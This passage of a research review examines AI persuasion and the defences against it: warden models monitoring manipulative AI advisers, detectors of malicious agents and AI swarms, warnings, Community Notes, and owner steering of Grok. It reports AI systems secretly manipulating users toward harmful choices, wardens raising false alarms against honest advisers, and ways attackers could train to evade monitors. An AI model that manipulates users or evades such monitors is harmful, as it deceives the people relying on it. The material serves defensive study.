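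How well this works on real people is uncertain. Many readers rely on a few sources they already know rather than choosing posts at random, which protects them if those sources are good. Confusion may also reduce trust in everyone, including the attacker. That would make it harder for an attacking government to persuade its neighbour to support a particular policy later.

### Rival AI campaigns

No published experiment seems to have tested rival AI campaigns on the same voters. Hackenburg and colleagues note that important political decisions usually involve rivals competing to persuade the same people. But no rival answered the AI in their experiments, in those by Chen and colleagues, or in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

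The combined effect of two opposing persuaders can't reliably be predicted by subtracting one's separate effect from the other's. If one AI moves opinion by 13 points and its rival moves other people by 8 in the opposite direction, someone who talks to both might end up 5 points from where they started. They might also side with whichever they heard last, or keep their original view because they now distrust both. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to hear from one AI, the other, both or neither, and by varying the order and number of messages. It would also need some questions with known answers, because opinion questions alone couldn't show whether hearing both AIs had led people to the truth or the two had merely cancelled each other out.

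## Can an AI assistant protect the person it serves?

To protect someone from a persuasive AI, it might be enough for a second AI, a "warden", to point out what the persuader is doing, without arguing the opposite case. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a warden on people making decisions with advice from an AI that, in half the cases, was secretly trying to mislead them.

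### How the warden works

The experiment has three roles. The adversary is a language model with a hidden goal, such as getting someone to hire the weaker of two candidates. The target is the person who has to decide. The warden is another model that reads everything the two write to each other.

In each turn, the adversary sends a message, the warden then either sends the target a private note or stays silent, and the target replies. After the last turn, the target makes a choice. The warden can't block or rewrite the adversary's messages, and the target can ignore the warden's notes. The warden also can't see the adversary's private reasoning, so it has to judge from the conversation alone.

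Wachowiak and colleagues used an ordinary commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the warden and did not train it for the job. The adversary was a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash. They instructed the warden to step in when it saw clear manipulation (such as false urgency or guilt), suspicious claims, rising pressure after a refusal, or attempts to get around normal procedures, and to stay silent if its concerns were speculative. In each note, the warden rated the risk as medium or high and gave a short warning with one concrete piece of advice.

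The 120 participants each made four decisions in conversations of 9 to 11 turns. Two of their four advisers, chosen at random, were honest, so that participants would not learn to distrust them all. Some participants had a warden throughout and the rest never had one. The adversary succeeded in 65.4% of conversations without a warden and in 30.4% with one.

| Decision | What the adversary wanted | Fall in its success with a warden (pp) |
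|---|---|---|
| Investing in one of three funds | A fund that paid it a high fee | 45 |
| Setting up a website with a coding assistant | Access to the user's whole home folder | 39 |
| Choosing a strategy to present to a board | The bold plan, though the data favoured the safe one | 38 |
| Hiring one of two candidates | The weaker candidate | 19 |

The fall in the hiring decision could be due to chance. Hiring also seems the most like a political decision, because it involves weighing one person's strengths against another's. By contrast, a request for someone's whole home folder is plainly excessive for building a website.

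The experiment also tested targeting. In one of each participant's two conversations with an adversary, the adversary had the participant's scores on a personality test and their answers about programming, chatbots and investing. This made no significant difference to any decision. The estimates ranged from 19 points less success in hiring to 20 points more in the board decision, but with only about 30 conversations in each group, differences of that size could easily arise by chance. Much larger simulations found no significant effect either. These results fit the earlier evidence that tailoring adds little to a conversation, though the human experiment was too small to be strong evidence by itself.

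### How a false alarm arises

In the investment decision, participants had to choose the fund that would maximise their returns, meaning the one with the highest expected value (the average payoff, weighted by how likely each outcome is). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fund called Anchor pays 100 tokens with 70% probability and 20 tokens otherwise, which averages 76. Another fund, Harbor, pays 50 or 70 tokens with equal probability, which averages 60. Anchor is the right choice even though it could pay as little as 20 tokens, while Harbor pays at least 50.

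A broker who earns more from Harbor will talk about its safety. In one of the real conversations, the participant had worked out that Anchor was better, but the broker kept pushing Harbor and playing down the importance of expected value. The warden pointed this out and advised the participant to "stick to your calculations". The warden is at its best in a case like this, because it could check the arithmetic and detect that the broker's argument contradicted the result.

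An honest broker will also keep recommending one fund, because that fund is the best. In another conversation, the warden warned a participant that the broker was "consistently emphasizing Anchor" and asking leading questions. Both statements may have been true, but the broker's advice was good. Some participants already worried about the worst outcome, and the warden added to that worry by treating the broker's interest in expected returns as a possible sign of manipulation. In the invented example, such a participant would switch to Harbor and give up 16 tokens on average.

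The warden made a similar mistake in the hiring decision, where it too often mistook honest discussion of the candidates' weaknesses for steering. In the website task, it objected to a reasonable request to read one project folder. This did less harm because participants usually offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading the specific file. In the board decision, participants with an honest adviser chose better when they had a warden.

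### What false alarms cost

Overall, participants with a warden followed good advice 8.6 percentage points less often. Each group had only about 120 honest conversations, so the true reduction could be close to zero or twice as large.

Whether a warden is worth using depends on how common manipulation is. Taken at face value, the figures mean that a warden prevents 35 bad decisions in every 100 conversations with an adversary and causes about 9 in every 100 with an honest adviser. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when at least a fifth of conversations are manipulative. For most people the share is probably far lower. But if falling for a manipulator does ten times as much harm as missing good advice, the warden is worthwhile once about one conversation in 40 is manipulative. That favours using wardens for large payments, passwords and similar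 decisions, and leaving them off for low-stakes requests such as recipes.

A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more manipulators. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) tested detectors on conversations between AI assistants and simulated users. When the detectors gave yes-or-no answers, they almost never flagged an honest assistant, but they missed 73% of the malicious ones. When they instead scored each assistant from 0 to 10, with a low threshold for raising the alarm, they missed 20%. Lowering the threshold further would catch more manipulators but would eventually also flag many honest assistants.

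### Does the warden need to be as capable as the persuader?

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which AI models played the targets. The conversations covered 14 decisions, including votes and access to classified files. In the main set of simulations, the adversary succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% with one. With a warden, the simulated targets also followed good advice 14.8 points less often, a larger drop than among people.

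The warden's capability made little difference. In each simulation, the adversary was the most capable of three models from the same developer or model family, and the target was the least capable. A warden only as capable as the target cut the adversary's success rate to 13.5%, and one as capable as the adversary cut it to 10.8%. This supports Buterin's view that a defender's AI can help a great deal even if it is weaker than the attacker's.

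Gemma 3 4B, the small model that judged so badly in the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, was one of the best wardens. A small model can apparently detect that someone is applying pressure even when it is a poor judge of who is right, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to run a warden on their own device.

But simulated targets are more obedient than people. They followed the warden's advice extremely closely when they faced an adversary, so the simulations are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how much one would protect a person. The simulations also leave some doubt about why wardens work. Telling the target to be suspicious worked almost as well as giving it a warden, although several wardens did better. But adversaries' success was 23 points lower against wardens that explained their concerns than against wardens that could only send a fixed alert. It is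 unclear whether people would also respond to the explanations, or whether having a warden would mainly put them on their guard.

### Other monitors

A tool called DISARM suggests what a monitor could achieve if it always knew what the persuader was trying to do. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing their money, while the chatbot tried to lead them towards a harmful belief. After its third reply, some participants were told that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they could see which replies used a manipulative tactic, and could click to see how the tactic worked and what hidden aim it might serve. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without the tool and 3.3 points with it.

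The tool knew all this because the chatbot wrote down its tactic and aim before each reply, and the researchers passed both to the tool. No real manipulator would cooperate like this. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, but gave up. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately with each other. An AI classifier's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

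The warden may have succeeded where this classifier failed because its task was easier. It only had to detect that someone was pushing the user towards a poor choice, not identify the tactic, and it often had the relevant facts.

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a monitor that had to recognise persuasion tactics itself, a cartoon dog that barked when it detected one. Their 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and prepare a presentation. In ten of its 28 replies, the chatbot tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or by praising a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative. Without help, participants followed its steering 71.7% of the time. With warnings they could dismiss, this fell to 53.7%, and the share who chose the worse hotel fell from 50% to 13%.

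Asking more of people did not clearly help. In one group, participants had to write a reply to each warning before they could continue, and they followed the steering 63% of the time. Two other groups learned about the tactics in advance and followed the steering about 60% of the time. None of these rates differed reliably from the rate among people with no help, but each group had only 30 people, so the briefings may well do some good.

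The warnings seem to have worked without making people better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and those who got warnings did not flag significantly more than the rest. Poonsiriwong and colleagues find this useful but also worrying, because a monitor that changes people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation is itself a form of persuasion. They want independent auditors to check such monitors.

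Only one of these tools has been tested in everyday use. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension that, for two weeks, flagged problems such as flattery and overconfidence in their own conversations. Nearly all said they had become more aware of the harms AI can do, but this did not necessarily change their behaviour noticeably. The trial did not include a deliberate attempt to persuade them, so it cannot show whether the flags would have protected them from one.

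### Warnings before the conversation

A warning shown in advance doesn't require a monitor. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short text before they talked to an AI about politics. It said that language models can sound convincing without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the AI's effect on opinion by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

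The warning reduced the shift by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and by 3.2 in the second, though the second result just missed statistical significance. Some participants in the second experiment were also told which side the AI would take, but this gave no detectable extra protection. A defender may therefore not need to know what a particular persuader wants. The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

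How well a warning protects people depends heavily on what it tells them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by about the same amount, 13.1 points, with a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated. It moved opinion by 6.3 points in a third group, who saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

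The label failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98 to 99% said so afterwards. Labels do no better on written messages, where people might have been less sure. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans. AI-written messages moved opinion on several policies by an average of 9.7 points, and telling people that an AI had written them made no significant difference. Since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. This disclosure is useful, but it seems to do little against persuasion.

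Disclosing the instructions also made people argue back more and support stronger penalties for the campaign. It is unclear which part of the disclosure had these effects. All the participants knew that a campaign promoting the policy had sent the chatbot, so its general purpose can't have been a complete surprise. The order to hide its goal may have bothered people more than the goal itself. This protection depends on the persuader telling the truth about its instructions, which a covert foreign operation would not do. The general warning that Orchinik and Rand tested doesn't have this weakness, because a browser, a school or a phone company could show it without the persuader's help.

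### Flattery and literacy

Warnings look much weaker against an AI that tells people what they want to hear. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw one that also warned that this could harm their relationships. Compared with people who saw no banner, both groups trusted the chatbot less and thought it less objective, but they were about as convinced that they had been in the right and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

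One explanation is that flattery works through the feeling of being understood, which the banners did not change. Another is that people accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them. The direction of the persuasion may also matter, because the political chatbots mostly argued against what people already thought, so a person who became suspicious could keep their old opinion. But someone who discounts a chatbot's support in a quarrel still has their own reasons for thinking they were right.

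The contrast with politics may also be smaller than it looks. The banners lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 to 0.09. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the others are almost as large. The experiment rules out a large benefit from the banners, but it can't show how much influence the flattery had or what share of it the banners removed, because nobody talked to a chatbot that didn't flatter them.

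A short lesson in how AI works may protect people from persuasion in several situations. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had participants play a language model in training, picking the next word and then choosing between answers to earn a reward. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. All 274 participants then met an AI that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money from them for no particular cause, or promoted certain hotels. The exercise lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of people would otherwise be persuaded, that would cut the share to about 37%. The result is only just statistically significant, so the true benefit could be much smaller.

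People who had done the exercise were also somewhat less likely to give to the charity, but those who gave donated more. This is a general problem with making people warier, because a warning that AI can be one-sided applies equally to a chatbot spreading a conspiracy theory and to one debunking it. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning also weakens accurate persuasion. If it does, it mainly protects whatever people already believe. A warden can in principle do better, because it responds to what the other party says.

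In politics, though, a general warning has an advantage over a warden that looks for manipulation, because political persuasion does not seem to need manipulation to work. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot relied on facts and evidence, and disclosing its instructions still halved its effect. People can discount a one-sided case once they know it is one-sided, even if no single sentence in it should be flagged.

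### What nobody has tested

In these experiments, the persuader had no chance to learn how to beat the defence. Under symmetric access, an attacker could run the same warden, practise against it thousands of times and keep whatever persuades without triggering a note. In simulations by Pi and colleagues, malicious assistants that only planned their strategy before the conversation looked less manipulative to the detector and met less resistance from users. A trained persuader might also turn the user against the warden, for example by predicting its objections and mocking them in advance. The defender could retrain the warden, but nobody knows who would stay ahead.

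The conversations were also short. A warden that reads one conversation at a time would flag nothing in the brief, occasional remarks that the chatbot made in the eight-week stealth experiment. To detect the pattern, it would need a record of months of conversations, which would be very private. The remarks had little effect in that experiment, but a persuader who had to avoid a warden would have a reason to refine the method.

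An assistant acting as a warden can protect its user only in conversations it can read, and only if it really works for that user. It won't hear a phone call unless the user lets it listen, and it can't follow a rumour through a group of friends who never talk to the persuader. If an attacker convinces someone's brother, the brother's honest message will look harmless. Protecting public feeds is a separate task that falls mainly to fact-checkers and platforms.

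Finally, people may stop paying attention to the alarms. In the watchdog experiment, the dog barked at about four of the 18 replies that were not meant to steer anyone. That was tolerable because it also caught nearly nine of the ten replies that were meant to, so about two out of three alarms were correct. If only one reply in 100 were manipulative in ordinary use, the same error rates would produce about 26 false alarms for every correct one, and most people would switch the dog off. Computer users already learn to click past security warnings. Smith and colleagues also worry about the opposite reaction, in which a visible monitor becomes a "protective honeypot" that makes people feel safe enough to keep talking to a manipulator they should have left. Their participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment could not show how many would have left.

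## Can fact-checkers and filters protect a whole population?

A warden watches one persuader on behalf of one person. It is much less useful when one operator runs hundreds of accounts that each pose as a different member of the public. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call such a network a malicious AI swarm in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025). To recognise one, a defender needs information that no single user has.

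### Faking a consensus

Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same message, which made them easy to spot. In an AI swarm, each account has its own personality and memory, uses the slang of the community it has joined, posts at irregular hours and answers replies. The accounts share which messages work, and can settle into a group long before the operator needs them.

An operator who posts under many names is trying to make an opinion look popular. People treat agreement among strangers as evidence, which is reasonable if the strangers made up their minds independently. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a typical stranger judges such claims correctly 60% of the time. If ten strangers independently say it is true, the chance that it is true rises to over 98%. If one operator wrote all ten messages, they count as one opinion at most, so the chance is no higher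 than 60%.

An assistant that reads one post at a time can't detect a coordinated group of fake accounts. Imagine that 40 accounts on a town's forum say they would welcome a foreign company's offer to buy the port. Each post is polite and says nothing false about the port, but together they give the false impression that 40 residents hold this view. Exposing the deception requires comparing the accounts' histories, timing and connections. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, make the same point about influence campaigns in general, and add that outside researchers often cannot get the data they would need. The writing itself offers little evidence, since people recognise AI-written text only 50 to 52% of the time, according to *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026).

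It is unclear how dangerous AI swarms are today. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) concludes that the components are emerging but that nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content from the Internet Research Agency's fake accounts in 2016, with no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. They blame human labour, blunt messages and slow learning, and AI could improve on all three. The evidence that such campaigns would then work comes largely from simulations. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, adding 80 opposing AI agents to a simulated discussion raised the share of opponents by 12.5% on abortion and 33.2% on capitalism. Simulated people may be much easier to sway than real ones.

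### Training a detector against an opponent that adapts

Platforms can look for accounts that behave in suspiciously similar ways, and they train detectors on campaigns they have already removed. These detectors tend to work poorly on new actors. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports tests of several detectors on Twitter's archives of state-backed campaigns, using a score on which 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is guessing. Detectors scored 0.84 to 0.92 on accounts from the state actor they had trained on, and 0.52 to 0.55 on accounts from a different one. Scores fell this far even though nobody in the archives was trying to evade these detectors.

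Tian and Rizoiu therefore trained a detector against simulated opponents that do try, in three stages.

1. A program learned to imitate accounts from 12 real campaigns. For each post, it chose the emotion, whether to write something or retweet, and how long to wait. A separate language model wrote the text.

2. The program and a detector took turns improving. The detector read an account's history one post at a time and decided whether to flag it, clear it or keep watching. Depending on the version of the game, the program earned rewards for escaping, for attracting reactions, or for both.

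3. The researchers ranked the resulting opponents by how hard they were to catch, and trained a final detector on them from the easiest to the hardest.

The final detector missed 15% of the adapting opponents, while one trained only on the archives missed 43%. Both wrongly flagged about a tenth of genuine accounts. But the final detector had been trained against these opponents, so the researchers also stopped updating it and trained new attackers to beat it. The table shows the share of fake accounts that each detector missed before and after the new attackers trained for 100 rounds.

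| How the attacker started out | Detector trained on archives only | Detector trained against opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating real campaigns | 41% → 78% | 15% → 23% |
| Trained to attract reactions | 28% → 52% | 12% → 18% |
| Trained to evade another detector | 46% → 81% | 16% → 22% |

Most of the gain remained. This is some of the best evidence that a defender who practises can stay ahead of an attacker who also practises, at least for a while. A real operator could train for more than 100 rounds, but a real platform would also keep updating its detector. Operators also have options the simulated attackers lacked, such as buying old accounts or paying real people to post. The archives end in February 2021, before language models could hold a convincing conversation.

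On real campaigns by actors it had never seen, Tian and Rizoiu's detector scored 0.81, against 0.62 for the one trained only on archives. An existing detector, IOHunter, scored 0.79, so practising against opponents brought little advantage over IOHunter when the real accounts were not adapting to the detector. IOHunter also uses the connections between accounts, while Tian and Rizoiu's detector judges each account separately. Combining the two approaches seems an obvious next step against swarms, whose members may each look ordinary.

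The experiment also suggests that fake accounts face a trade-off between attracting attention and avoiding detection, since attackers trained only to attract reactions often became easier to catch. The most successful of them retweeted emotional posts about once a minute, which is how the archived campaigns had behaved when Twitter caught them. But an attacker that had first learned to evade a detector could then pursue reactions too and lose very little of its ability to hide.

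False alarms are the more immediate problem. If 100 of 10,000 accounts belong to an influence operation, a detector that catches 85% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 85 fake accounts and 990 genuine ones. A platform could use such a detector to decide which accounts to investigate, but not to ban them automatically. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest passing the platform's warnings to users through optional "AI shields", browser tools that label posts from suspected swarms and let people hide them. These warnings would give a personal assistant information about activity across the platform that it otherwise lacks, but with error rates like these, most of the accounts labelled would belong to real people.

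### AI-written notes and public chatbots

Fact-checkers can assess a claim regardless of who posted it. Early results for AI fact-checks were poor. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), checks written by a language model did not improve people's average ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while checks written by humans did. The language model tested is now several generations old.

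AI now writes about half the Community Notes that appear on X. Volunteers propose notes on posts and rate each other's proposals, and X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This rule makes it hard for one faction to get its notes shown, although a swarm could in principle build up accounts on both sides and have them agree. Outside developers have been able to connect AI writers since September 2025, but people's ratings still determine which notes appear.

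Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest of these writers in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work for SpaceXAI, which built the writer. In June 2026 it produced 52% of the notes X showed, while using 22% of the volunteers' ratings. It uses fewer ratings by predicting which posts will get a successful note, discarding weak drafts, and deleting notes that start to get bad ratings. On 42% of the posts with a successful note, only AI had proposed one. The number of notes shown per day grew by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived.

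An independent test supports the claim that these notes are good. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning raters all preferred the AI notes on average, though the difference was smallest on the right. Centrists rated the AI notes about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. The AI had little or no advantage on posts containing AI-generated content, which is worrying if attackers use more of it. These ratings measure helpfulness, and a note can be rated helpful and still be wrong. An earlier study, cited by Miller and colleagues, found 97% of notes on COVID-19 entirely accurate, but it predates the AI writers.

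Many people ask a chatbot in public instead of waiting for a note. Between February and September 2025, X users made 1.67 million English-language requests for Grok, X's own chatbot, or Perplexity to check posts, according to *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026). Indicator reported that the most common message Grok received in its first six months on the platform was a question about whether something was true. Grok usually answers within seconds.

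Grok's accuracy is harder to establish. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a test on 188 posts in which an older version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time. Professionals agreed with each other only 59.3% of the time, so the low figure partly reflects how unclear many posts are. In the paper's own data from early 2026, only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so most readers have to take the verdict on trust. Breaking news is even harder to check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes large amounts of AI-made footage of strikes that never happened and recycled pictures from other wars.

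### Most checks come late or not at all

Wack and Warren sampled 29,294 posts that someone had asked Grok to check. Volunteers or AI writers had proposed a note on 15.6% of them, and X displayed one on 3.3%. The posts with displayed notes were somewhat more popular and had 5.3% of the likes. Many of the other posts did not need a correction. Of those on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true. Even so, most false posts that people doubted probably never got a public note.

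Delay reduces the benefit further. X sends AI note writers feeds of posts that users have complained about or questioned. In June 2026, the median post was about three hours old when it entered the largest feed and ten hours old when it entered the smallest, although a tenth of posts reached the largest within nine minutes. In practice, a note then needs at least ten ratings to appear. Among proposed notes that had not yet been accepted or rejected, 54% had fewer than ten. AI can now write notes quickly and cheaply, but the number of people willing to rate them has not kept up. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a newer format in which Grok drafts a note and volunteers suggest improvements, which requires even more work from the volunteers.

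Notes slow the spread of a post once they are attached. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% afterwards. That cut reduces a post's total reposts by only 23% if half of them would have come before the note, and by under 5% if nine tenths would have. A note therefore prevents far more reposts if it is attached in the first hour than on the following day.

Grok's speed helps only the people who ask, and they already have some doubt, since someone who believes a forged video has no reason to ask about it. *Asking Grok* (2026) describes public checking by chatbot as "widely adopted but shallowly used" and finds that it runs alongside Community Notes without coordination. According to research that Wack and Warren cite, Grok's answers often reach only small audiences.

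### Do people learn to check for themselves?

If using a fact-checker taught people to judge claims without it, the benefit would extend to posts that nobody has checked. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) tested this with 961 Americans. One group got a verdict and its sources from an AI fact-checker called Althea. In a second group, Althea guided people through the evidence and asked for their own judgment along the way. A third group checked claims however they normally would, and a fourth read unrelated news. Ten days later, participants judged new claims without help.

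| What participants did at first | Correct straight afterwards | Correct on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Got Althea's verdict | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Explored the evidence with Althea | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Searched for themselves | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Read unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

Althea helped people a great deal while they were using it, but afterwards they were no better at judging new claims than people who had read the news. Guiding people through the evidence worked no better than giving them a verdict. Much of what people had learned about the original claims also faded. Those given a verdict judged 85% of these claims correctly straight afterwards, but only 58% ten days later.

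The result for people who searched for themselves is less certain. The researchers recruited that group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and only 46% returned for the second session, compared with 67 to 75% in the other groups. Those who returned may have been more careful people to begin with. The researchers also did not record which sources these participants used, so some may have asked a chatbot. If independent searching does build lasting skill, it will be hard to get people to do it. People in this group rated their second session 3.5 out of 5, while every other session got at least 4.4.

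A public that relies on AI fact-checkers will probably need them indefinitely. This may be acceptable for people who always have one at hand, just as most people no longer need to read a map. But it is a poor defence against claims people hear from a neighbour, which they may not stop to check.

### Proof of origin and proof of personhood

Another approach is to verify where content comes from, or that a real person is behind an account, but neither check shows that a message is true.

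A camera or publisher can attach a cryptographic signature to a file. If the signature is valid, the file came from whoever holds the signing key and nobody has altered it since. This is strong protection against forged clips attributed to a broadcaster. But a signed file can still show a staged event or carry a false caption, and a missing signature doesn't show that a file is fake, because most genuine files don't have one. A watermark instead marks content as AI-generated. Schroeder and colleagues want AI developers to add watermarks, but anyone running an open-weight model can leave them out.

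Proof of personhood shows that a human being controls an account, ideally without revealing who that person is. If each person can verify only one account, an operator who wants 10,000 verified accounts needs 10,000 people to lend, sell or lose theirs. This would make swarms far more expensive, so proof of personhood is the most direct defence against a fake consensus. But it can't show that the person wrote the message. In what Olejnik and colleagues call cyborg propaganda, real people post material that an AI has prepared for them centrally, so all of their accounts would pass the check.

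Schroeder and colleagues warn that proof of personhood is "no panacea". Millions of people have no formal identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and attackers can hijack verified accounts. They would put more effort into regulating the companies that sell fake followers and influence campaigns at very low prices. This seems sensible, since sellers of fake accounts could also trade in verified ones.

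### Could cheap checking make honesty pay?

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes tools that could change what people choose to say in the first place. Forethought is the research organisation that published Linch's doubts about laboratory persuasion. It describes five tools:

- notes like those on X, but for any web page
- highlighting of misleading rhetoric as people read
- track records showing how often public figures' claims and predictions turn out right
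- tests that rank AI systems for honesty and lack of bias
- a way to trace any claim back to the evidence behind it

Forethought estimates that an AI could consider a short post and write a note for 1 to 10 cents, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. Assessing a public figure's track record might cost anything from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, but many people could share the result. Highlighting rhetoric is expensive if each reader pays separately. An hour's reading is about 600 sentences, and five AI calls of 1,000 tokens (fragments of text) per sentence would use three million tokens, costing at least $1 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. Some rhetoric may also be hard to identify. In an early test, *Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) found that language models could reliably recognise appeals to fear and authority but often failed on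 red herrings and attacks on someone's reputation. Most of those models are now old.

The larger claim is that societies can settle into either of two stable patterns. In one, people expect honesty, so they investigate suspicious claims and punish liars, which usually makes honesty the best policy. In the other, everyone lies, liars face little punishment, and honest people are at a disadvantage. Forethought argues that making claims easier to check could push a society towards the honest pattern.

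Whether fact-checking deters a politician from lying depends on the chance of exposure and the number of votes exposure loses. Suppose a false claim wins 1,000 votes and exposure loses 4,000. Lying then gains votes on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 25%, and tools that raise the chance to 40% would make honesty the better choice. But if exposure loses only 500 votes, because supporters don't care or don't believe the checker, lying gains votes even when exposure is certain. Cheap checking affects the chance of exposure much more directly than it affects how voters react. Forethought expects unreliable sources to attack the tools that rate them, and perhaps to build rival ones.

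The argument also applies mainly to people with a reputation to lose. Forethought partly acknowledges this by limiting its description of an honest society to "non-anonymous actors". If readers expose a fake account, its operator can replace it the same day. Easy fact-checking would therefore put more pressure on a senator than on a network of fake accounts, unless people also learned to give anonymous accounts less weight.

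Forethought treats adoption as the most serious difficulty. These tools are most valuable when many people benefit from them, but most people will not care enough to seek them out. Those who do probably already check what they read, although nobody seems to have measured whether the people most at risk are the least likely to adopt such tools. Forethought suggests building the tools into platforms and browsers, or giving them to journalists and other experts whom the public already relies on. A note that appears under a post by default reaches people who would never install anything, but it also gives whoever runs the platform a great deal of influence over what counts as misleading.

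### When general distrust helps the attacker

Warnings about fake accounts may make people doubt real ones. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some attackers may welcome exposure, because the news that a discussion was full of AI accounts can cause as much confusion as the accounts themselves. People will also accuse genuine users of being bots, and attackers can do so deliberately. If people stop trusting strangers online, they may retreat into private groups or listen only to celebrities and large brands, which suits an attacker who only wants confusion.

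Defenders could make the remaining human voices even harder to find if they flooded a platform with corrections. Schroeder and colleagues want AI agents to respond with accurate information only where a platform has detected manipulation, and with clear labels and human oversight.

Correcting only falsehoods can also make people doubt true information. Wack and Warren cite a survey experiment in which fact-checks and media-literacy lessons reduced belief in false information but made true information seem less credible. They also cite a review of 67 experimental articles in which people were worse at recognising true news than false news. According to Grok, about half of the doubted posts in their own data were accurate, so many of the people who asked about them needed reassurance rather than a correction.

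Community Notes can't yet show people who wrongly doubt a true post that it is accurate. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming that posts in the sample were accurate, but X's rules allow a note to appear only if it calls the post misleading. X says it plans to let confirming notes earn the "helpful" rating they need to appear. That could help these readers, and Grok's answers already help those who ask.

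## What if the assistant itself is compromised?

An assistant that someone uses every day already has the attention and trust that outside persuaders have to win, which makes it worth capturing. The company that runs it can steer it, and outsiders can plant material in what it reads or try to persuade it directly. A user can also ask it to filter out views they dislike, which may leave them unable to discover their own mistakes.

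### Steering by the owner

In May 2025 Grok kept telling X users about "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Newsday noted that the posts echoed the views of Elon Musk, whose company xAI ran the chatbot. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI blamed an employee who had bypassed its review process to change Grok's instructions. It had given a similar explanation in February, after Grok briefly censored some sources. The company promised stricter reviews, a monitoring team and public access to Grok's instructions. The change was too clumsy to persuade many people, but by xAI's account a single employee was able to make it.

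Later changes were harder to notice, and they show that Grok's owner could shift its politics, though not precisely. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). The New York Times then put 41 political questions to Grok using the instructions xAI had given it at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July 2025, more than half of the answers had moved right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData (2025).

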